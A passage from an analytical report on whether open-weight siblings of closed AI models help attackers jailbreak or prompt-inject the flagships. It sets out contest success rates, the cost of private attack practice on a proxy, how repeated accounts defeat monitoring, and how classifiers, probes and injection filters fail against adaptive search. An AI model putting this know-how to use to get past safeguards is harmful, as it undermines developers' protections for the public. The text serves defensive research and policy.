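Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest target. About one attempt in 200 succeeded, and contestants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios after about 12,000 attempts. A good proxy would be most useful against a target like that, but the contest didn't include any closed flagship together with its open sibling, so its results can't show whether a sibling would have helped.

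These figures depend on who chose to attack which target. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, injections aimed at Gemini 2.5 Flash in one scenario succeeded 9.3% of the time without a filter and 23.8% with one. The filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack, so the difference probably arose because contestants with different skills tried the two versions, or because people reused what they had learned on the first.

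### What private practice is worth

GCG normally tests 512 inputs at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to find one 20-token string. Sending that many requests to a flagship would be slow, expensive and conspicuous, but an attacker can run them in private on a downloaded model. A finished attack works until the developer fixes the weakness, and the attacker can then use the proxy to look for another.

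The benefit of this privacy depends on how often developers close the accounts of people who make repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *s*. After a failed attempt, the developer closes the account with probability *b*, and otherwise the attacker tries again. The probability P of succeeding before losing the account satisfies

P = s + (1 − s)(1 − b)P

because an attacker who fails and keeps the account is back where they started. Solving for P gives

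P = s / [s + (1 − s)b]

The table uses invented figures, in which practice on a proxy raises the success rate per attempt from 1% to 3.5%.

| Chance of losing the account after a failure | Succeeds first, without a proxy | Succeeds first, after practice on a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 34% | 64% |
| 10% | 9% | 27% |
| 50% | 2% | 7% |

The proxy only saves time if the developer never closes accounts, because an attacker without it also succeeds eventually. If the developer closes accounts quickly, the proxy triples the attacker's chance of success, though it remains low. An attacker who can open new accounts does better in every row except the first. With five accounts and a 10% chance that each failed attempt closes the one in use, the probability of success rises to 38% without the proxy and 79% with it.

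The studies count the queries attackers needed, but they don't measure *b*. In the contests, Gray Swan AI invited people to attack the models, so they lost little but time by persisting. For every model in the 2026 contest, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Developers who rely on monitoring should publish evidence that it stops repeated attempts. They could hire attackers to work under ordinary account rules, then report how many lost their accounts before succeeding and how many came back with new ones. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell which row of the table applies.

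Researchers or contestants carried out all the attacks in these studies, so none is a documented case of a criminal using an open sibling to attack a flagship. Panfilov and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the real-world harm from jailbroken models had so far been limited. A developer would also have trouble recognising such misuse, because an attack perfected on someone's own computer reaches the flagship as a single request, with no failed attempts before it.

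### Safeguards that a proxy lacks

An attacker who practises on open weights learns nothing about the input and output classifiers around the flagship. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of the classifiers that Anthropic builds to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They paid people to find *universal jailbreaks*, single strategies that work on most harmful questions in a field. They tested each strategy on eight questions and counted it as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

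| System | Queries by attackers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
| One classifier that reads the input and output together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |

The improvement from the first row to the second could easily be chance, since the second row rests on only two vulnerabilities. But the group had good reason to expect an improvement. Attackers had beaten the older system by getting the model to disguise its answers, and a classifier that sees the question alongside the answer can more easily recognise the disguise.

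The final version added *probes*, small classifiers that read the protected model's internal states as it writes. This version flagged 0.05% of ordinary exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no attack got answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's.

These are strong results, but Anthropic was testing its own product, and the classifiers cover only one group of subjects. The attackers in the paid programme were also not the strongest available. None of them found a strategy that got the system in the table's last row to answer all eight questions, but expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

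Government testing also suggests that safeguards have made attacks harder but not impossible. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time rose from minutes to several hours. If most of the extra time goes into getting past classifiers, practising on an open sibling won't save much time.

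Filters against prompt injection have done much worse. Nasr and colleagues tested four of them with several models. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, including the share of ordinary tasks the assistant still completed.

| Filter | Fixed injection | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
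| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The filters that stopped the most attacks also interfered the most with ordinary work. Injections are hard to filter because a successful one can look like a routine note in a calendar or an email, whereas detailed instructions for a weapon are recognisable wherever they appear. The search received each filter's verdict and confidence score, which a company does not have to reveal. An attacker working only on a proxy sees neither, so a transferred attack is more comparable to the fixed injection.

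### Multiplying two failure rates

Suppose that attacks from a proxy break the flagship's own refusals 70% of the time, as the gpt-oss jailbreaks did on GPT-5, and that the outside safeguards miss 5% of attacks. If the two failures are independent, the joint success rate is

0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035

or 3.5%. An attacker who could make 20 independent attempts would still succeed at least once about half the time.

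The failures may not be independent. The correct formula is

P(success) = P(model yields) × P(safeguards miss, given that the model yields)

and the second factor may differ from 5%. Of 1,000 attacks, 700 break the model and 50 get past the safeguards. With independence, 35 do both. If every attack that gets past the safeguards also breaks the model, 50 do both, and the rate is 5%. If the attacks that get past the safeguards are all ones that the model refuses, the rate is zero.

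Some inputs that get past the model's refusal training may also get past a classifier, for example because they look harmless. When the same company builds both, similar training data could leave them with the same gaps, and Cunningham and colleagues built their larger classifiers from Anthropic's own Claude Haiku models. A probe is even more closely tied to the model it protects, so an input that weakens the model's internal signal of harm could mislead the probe too. Successful jailbreaks weakened this signal in most of the models that Ball's group studied. An open sibling with nearly the same weights as the flagship might also let an outsider build an approximate copy of the probe, an exception to the rule that proxies don't reproduce outside safeguards. Combining different kinds of classifier reduces the overlap, and Cunningham's group found that probes and separate classifiers tend to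 catch different things.

An attack that hides its meaning from a classifier can also make the model less capable. Two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. Some attacks that get past the safeguards therefore produce answers of little use.

The 5% miss rate is a greater source of error than any overlap, because it applies to the attacks used to measure it. PIGuard blocked every fixed injection that would otherwise have worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its measured miss rate was zero. Multiplying zero by the adaptive search's 100% success rate without a filter predicts that no attack would succeed, but the search got past both PIGuard and the model in 71% of scenarios. If a similar search raised the miss rate in the example from 5% to 50%, the joint rate would rise from 3.5% to 35%. To run that search,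 the attacker needs feedback from the safeguards, which an open sibling doesn't provide unless the developer publishes the safeguards too.

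## What developers and governments have said about open siblings

A developer can change the safeguards outside its models at any time, but it can't recall published weights, so it should ask before release whether an open model will help people attack a closed one. OpenAI has explained its decision to release gpt-oss in unusual detail, but its documents focus on the harm people could do with the open model itself.

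### How OpenAI assessed gpt-oss

OpenAI holds that tests of an open model "would ideally reflect the range of ways that downstream actors can modify the model". It therefore retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible, as a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing might, and described the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). It first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model less capable. For biology, it then trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist data. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking contests.

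The retrained gpt-oss mostly did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its "High" risk level. In biology it beat o3 on one of four internal tests, by one point. In cybersecurity it did not beat o3 on any test, and without hints neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks. It did slightly better in biology than other open models, though OpenAI had not retrained those. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level, and the results contributed to the decision to release it.

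Neither the model card nor the main text of the study discusses whether gpt-oss could help someone attack OpenAI's closed models. The card compares gpt-oss with o4-mini on jailbreaks, but it measures each model's resistance separately, not whether attacks transfer between them. OpenAI may still have tested transfer, and a company that found a high transfer rate would have good reason not to publicize it.

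OpenAI also asked METR and SecureBio, two organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities, and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its retraining method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. The model card describes those 11 and three others that the reviewers had marked as urgent. None of the 14 concerns attacks on closed models, which is unsurprising given what OpenAI had asked the reviewers to examine.

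OpenAI rejected one recommendation that concerned using open and closed models together. The reviewers apparently wanted to know how much someone could accomplish by using a closed model and switching to the open one whenever the closed model refused. Suppose a closed model completes 80 of 100 steps in a harmful project and refuses the other 20. If the open model can complete 12 of those, the attacker gets 92 steps done without breaking any safeguard. OpenAI declined to run the test because its closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks it used, so the result would have been a poor guide to real malicious tasks. Any capable open model could take over some of the refused steps, so the risk does not depend on the open model being a sibling.

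The assumptions behind the worst-case study help to explain why it leaves out transfer. The researchers compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, which they call "an upper-bound proxy for what an adversary could achieve through jailbreaking". They were thus treating the closed model as already breakable. A simple formula shows what follows from that:

added harm = harm done with the open model + (q₁ − q₀) × harm done with a broken flagship

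Here q₀ is the chance that an attacker breaks the flagship without the sibling, and q₁ is the chance with it. OpenAI estimated the first term. If attackers can always break the flagship, q₀ and q₁ are both 1 and the second term is zero.

The assumption was reasonable for o3, which OpenAI considered not very dangerous even without refusals. It is less reasonable for a flagship whose developer relies on safeguards to keep users from accessing dangerous abilities. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology when gpt-oss came out. If q₀ is 0.1 and q₁ is 0.3, publishing the sibling adds a fifth of the harm that a broken flagship could do. The second term grows as flagships become more capable, but it can't be large unless the flagship is fairly hard to break without help.

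### What other developers report

Most developers publish less than OpenAI about the risks of their open models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) checks the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 for five kinds of safety measure.

| Measure | Families whose documents mention it |
|---|---|
| Filtering or selecting training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
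| Training the model to resist harmful modification | 0 of 10 |
| Testing the model after harmful modification | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Ways to trace copies of the model | 0 of 10 |

The documents for Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 each have one to three sentences on training data and nothing on the other four measures. The survey notes that a developer may do more than it reports. It did not check whether developers had tested attacks on their closed models.

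Researchers have mostly neglected the question too. Casper's group lists 16 unsolved technical problems in managing open models, and none is about attacks that transfer to closed ones. They cite Angell's study of transfer, but only as an example of how distillation can weaken an open model's safeguards.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) contains a more detailed list of risks, including the removal of safeguards, the loss of monitoring and the spread of unlabelled AI content. The list does not include attacks on the developer's own closed models. The closest entry concerns flaws that spread from an open model to the products people build on it.

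The omission is striking because Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, makes the GLM models, and Fu's group had already used one of them to attack Z.AI's own chat product. Tse and colleagues say their list reflects current evidence and that they will add to it. The list does include realistic attack testing, but as a benefit of open weights.

### Government and international reports

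In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications policy, recommended that the government gather evidence about open weights before restricting them. It based this advice on *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. An open sibling's usefulness as a proxy adds to its marginal risk only to the extent that the sibling is a better proxy than the open models already available.

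The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A flagship could be in that group when its small open sibling is not, so the flagship's risk assessment may be the better place to consider whether attacks developed on the sibling would work on the flagship.

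The clearest official warning is one sentence in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of evidence by an international group of experts. According to the review, malicious actors may be able to use open models to "identify vulnerabilities in similar closed models", and these vulnerabilities are harder to find using closed models alone because providers control and monitor access. The review cites one source for the claim and gives no transfer rate. It also doesn't define "similar", which could refer to a shared developer, design or level of ability.

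Some catalogues of AI risks also list transfer attacks. PromptRiskDB's entry *Transferable adversarial attacks from open to closed-source models* covers open models in general, not siblings specifically. It describes attacks that can be generated automatically and that work despite the closed model's defences. The wording appears to come from *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue meant to help people write technical standards. The suggested defences seem generic, since they include deepfake detection, which would do nothing against a text jailbreak.

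*Can Open Be Too Open?* (October 2026) argues that openness may reduce the safety of all models, including closed ones, because attacks built with a model's weights sometimes work even on unrelated models. The evidence supports a weaker version of this claim, since image attacks transfer widely but most text attacks from unrelated open models fail on newer closed ones.

Official recommendations for testing still focus on how people might modify the open model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, calls for worst-case tests that include harmful fine-tuning. A developer could follow that advice fully and still not learn whether its open model helps people attack its flagship.

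### Testing transfer before release

A developer can run the tests that outsiders can't. It can measure how well the two models' gradients align, and it can attack the flagship with and without its safeguards, using both the sibling and an unrelated open model as proxies. These tests would probably require far fewer resources than the retraining OpenAI did for gpt-oss, because they don't require training a new model.

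Even a clean result has limits. If *n* independent attacks all fail, the highest success rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the *p* that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With no successes in 300 attempts, the true success rate could still be about 1%. The result also applies only to the search method the developer used. The SecAlign experiments showed that a stronger search can find attacks that transfer where ordinary GCG finds none.

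Developers also release new flagships after publishing a sibling. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the same month as gpt-oss, so a test on o3 alone would not have covered GPT-5. A developer therefore needs to test each new flagship with attacks developed on every sibling it has already published. If the flagship is vulnerable, the developer can still retrain it or delay its launch, but it is too late to do either for the sibling.

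### Making the sibling less like the flagship

A developer could give its open and closed models different safety training. The best evidence that this would reduce attack transfer comes from the two gpt-oss models, which shared their safety training and were much better proxies for each other than outside models were. In TrapSuffix, attacks on the original models failed on versions trained specifically to resist them. Meta hasn't reported whether the open Muse Spark's extra safety training reduced transfer to the hosted version. The main drawback is that the developer has to maintain two training methods, one of which may be worse.

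Retraining removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals, so refusal training gives little protection against a determined attacker who only wants the open model. But an attacker who wants the flagship can use the open model's refusals to develop jailbreaks. A sibling with no refusal training would be of little use for this, but it would also leave ordinary users and businesses that build on the model unprotected, and most of them will never retrain it. Training the sibling to refuse by a different method from the flagship's would keep that protection.

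Changing the pretraining data is a different measure because it affects what the model knows. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that removing harmful examples from training data can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added later. But Wallace and colleagues cut several biology-related datasets by about half for gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which was trained without that cut. Casper and colleagues conclude that the effect of filtering out whole areas of science seems to last, while the effect of filtering out toxic text or examples of compliance with harmful requests does not.

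Removing dangerous knowledge from an open sibling would not necessarily reduce the transfer of attacks to the flagship. A sibling without knowledge of a dangerous subject may still begin to comply with a request about it, and the attacker could send the same prompt to a flagship that can answer it. The attacker would lose only the ability to use the sibling to check whether the answers are accurate. None of the experiments described here compares transfer from filtered and unfiltered versions of the same open model.

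### Delaying release and relying on safeguards

Delaying an open model's release gives the developer's closed flagship time to become less like it. Ye's experiments suggest this can happen, since a weakness that gpt-oss shared with o4-mini was smaller in the GPT-5 series. A developer could hold back the open model until after replacing the closed model that most resembles it, though companies that build on the older closed model through the API may still be using it.

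*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which developers postpone open release when they can't make it safe. Delay hurts researchers and users, and it protects the flagship less if rivals publish equally good proxies in the meantime. Casper and colleagues put open models 6 to 12 months behind closed ones, so during a year's delay an attacker could get an unrelated model of similar ability, though it would lack the sibling's particular weaknesses.

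A developer can also release only part of a model. In a *split deployment*, users run some layers and the developer keeps the rest on its servers. An attacker could not compute the full gradient privately, because the developer would see the requests. But attackers may be able to reconstruct the withheld layers, and Casper's group says researchers don't yet know how hard this is for large models. Split deployment also slows the model down, because each token has to pass between the user's computer and the developer's servers.

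Of these measures, only safeguards outside the model can still be applied to attacks from siblings a developer has already released, and they work against other proxies too. Anthropic's classifier tests show that they can make some jailbreaks take much more effort, while most injection filters in Nasr's tests did little against an adaptive attacker. Some developers publish safety classifiers with their open models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian. If a company used the same classifier to protect its closed model, attackers could practise in private against both the open sibling and the classifier. Publishing a classifier helps businesses that run the open model, so the simplest solution is to protect the flagship with a different one.

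*International AI Safety Report 2025* (November 2025 update) called techniques for reducing the risks of open models immature. That judgement still seems fair for sibling attacks. Outside safeguards have the most supporting evidence, and pre-release testing would show whether a developer needs the other measures.

### Open siblings in defenders' hands

Open siblings also help researchers find weaknesses in closed models. Researchers can practice attacks on them in private, as attackers can, and then report what they find. In 2023, Zou's group reported attack suffixes that it had developed on unrelated open models. The main argument against publishing a sibling is that it may share the flagship's weaknesses, but if it does, it should also be more useful for this research than an unrelated model.

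OpenAI did not train gpt-oss's written reasoning to look acceptable, because that might teach the model to hide misbehaviour. It also hoped that outsiders would study ways of monitoring the reasoning. Anyone can therefore read the model's reasoning about a safety rule before it refuses. This could help researchers explain why a jailbreak works on OpenAI's models and help attackers improve one.

Whether publishing a sibling helps defenders more than attackers depends partly on who finds a shared weakness first. Suppose researchers take H months on average to find it and attackers take A months, with each group equally likely to succeed in any month. Suppose also that the developer fixes the weakness as soon as a researcher reports it. Attackers get there first with probability H/(A + H), and researchers then need another H months on average. The average time for which attackers can use the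 weakness is therefore

H² / (A + H)

The figures below are invented.

| Effect of publishing the sibling | Researchers' average time | Attackers' average time | Average time attackers can use the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sibling published | 12 months | 12 months | 6.0 months |
| Both groups four times as fast | 3 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| Only researchers faster | 3 months | 12 months | 0.6 months |
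| Only attackers faster | 12 months | 3 months | 9.6 months |

If an open sibling speeds up attackers and defenders equally, the flagship becomes safer, because attackers have less time before the fix. The result is worse if only attackers benefit or if the developer is slow to act on reports. This also assumes that someone would eventually have found the weakness without the sibling. If the developer would otherwise have replaced the flagship before anyone noticed the weakness, publishing the sibling could expose a flaw that would never have mattered. A fix to the flagship doesn't reach downloaded copies of the sibling, but if the fix is thorough, those copies no longer help against the flagship.

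Developers can improve the balance by encouraging researchers to look for safety problems. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it offered a prize fund of $500,000 for new safety problems in gpt-oss-20b and promised to publish a report and a dataset of confirmed findings. The challenge was about the open model, so to protect its closed models too, OpenAI would have to try the confirmed attacks on them and fix whatever worked. Reporting what share of the attacks transferred, even without publishing the attacks themselves, would also provide direct evidence of how good a proxy gpt-oss-20b is.

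Casper and colleagues note that some other major open-weight developers don't consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in their way. These obstacles slow researchers down, but attackers can ignore the legal ones.
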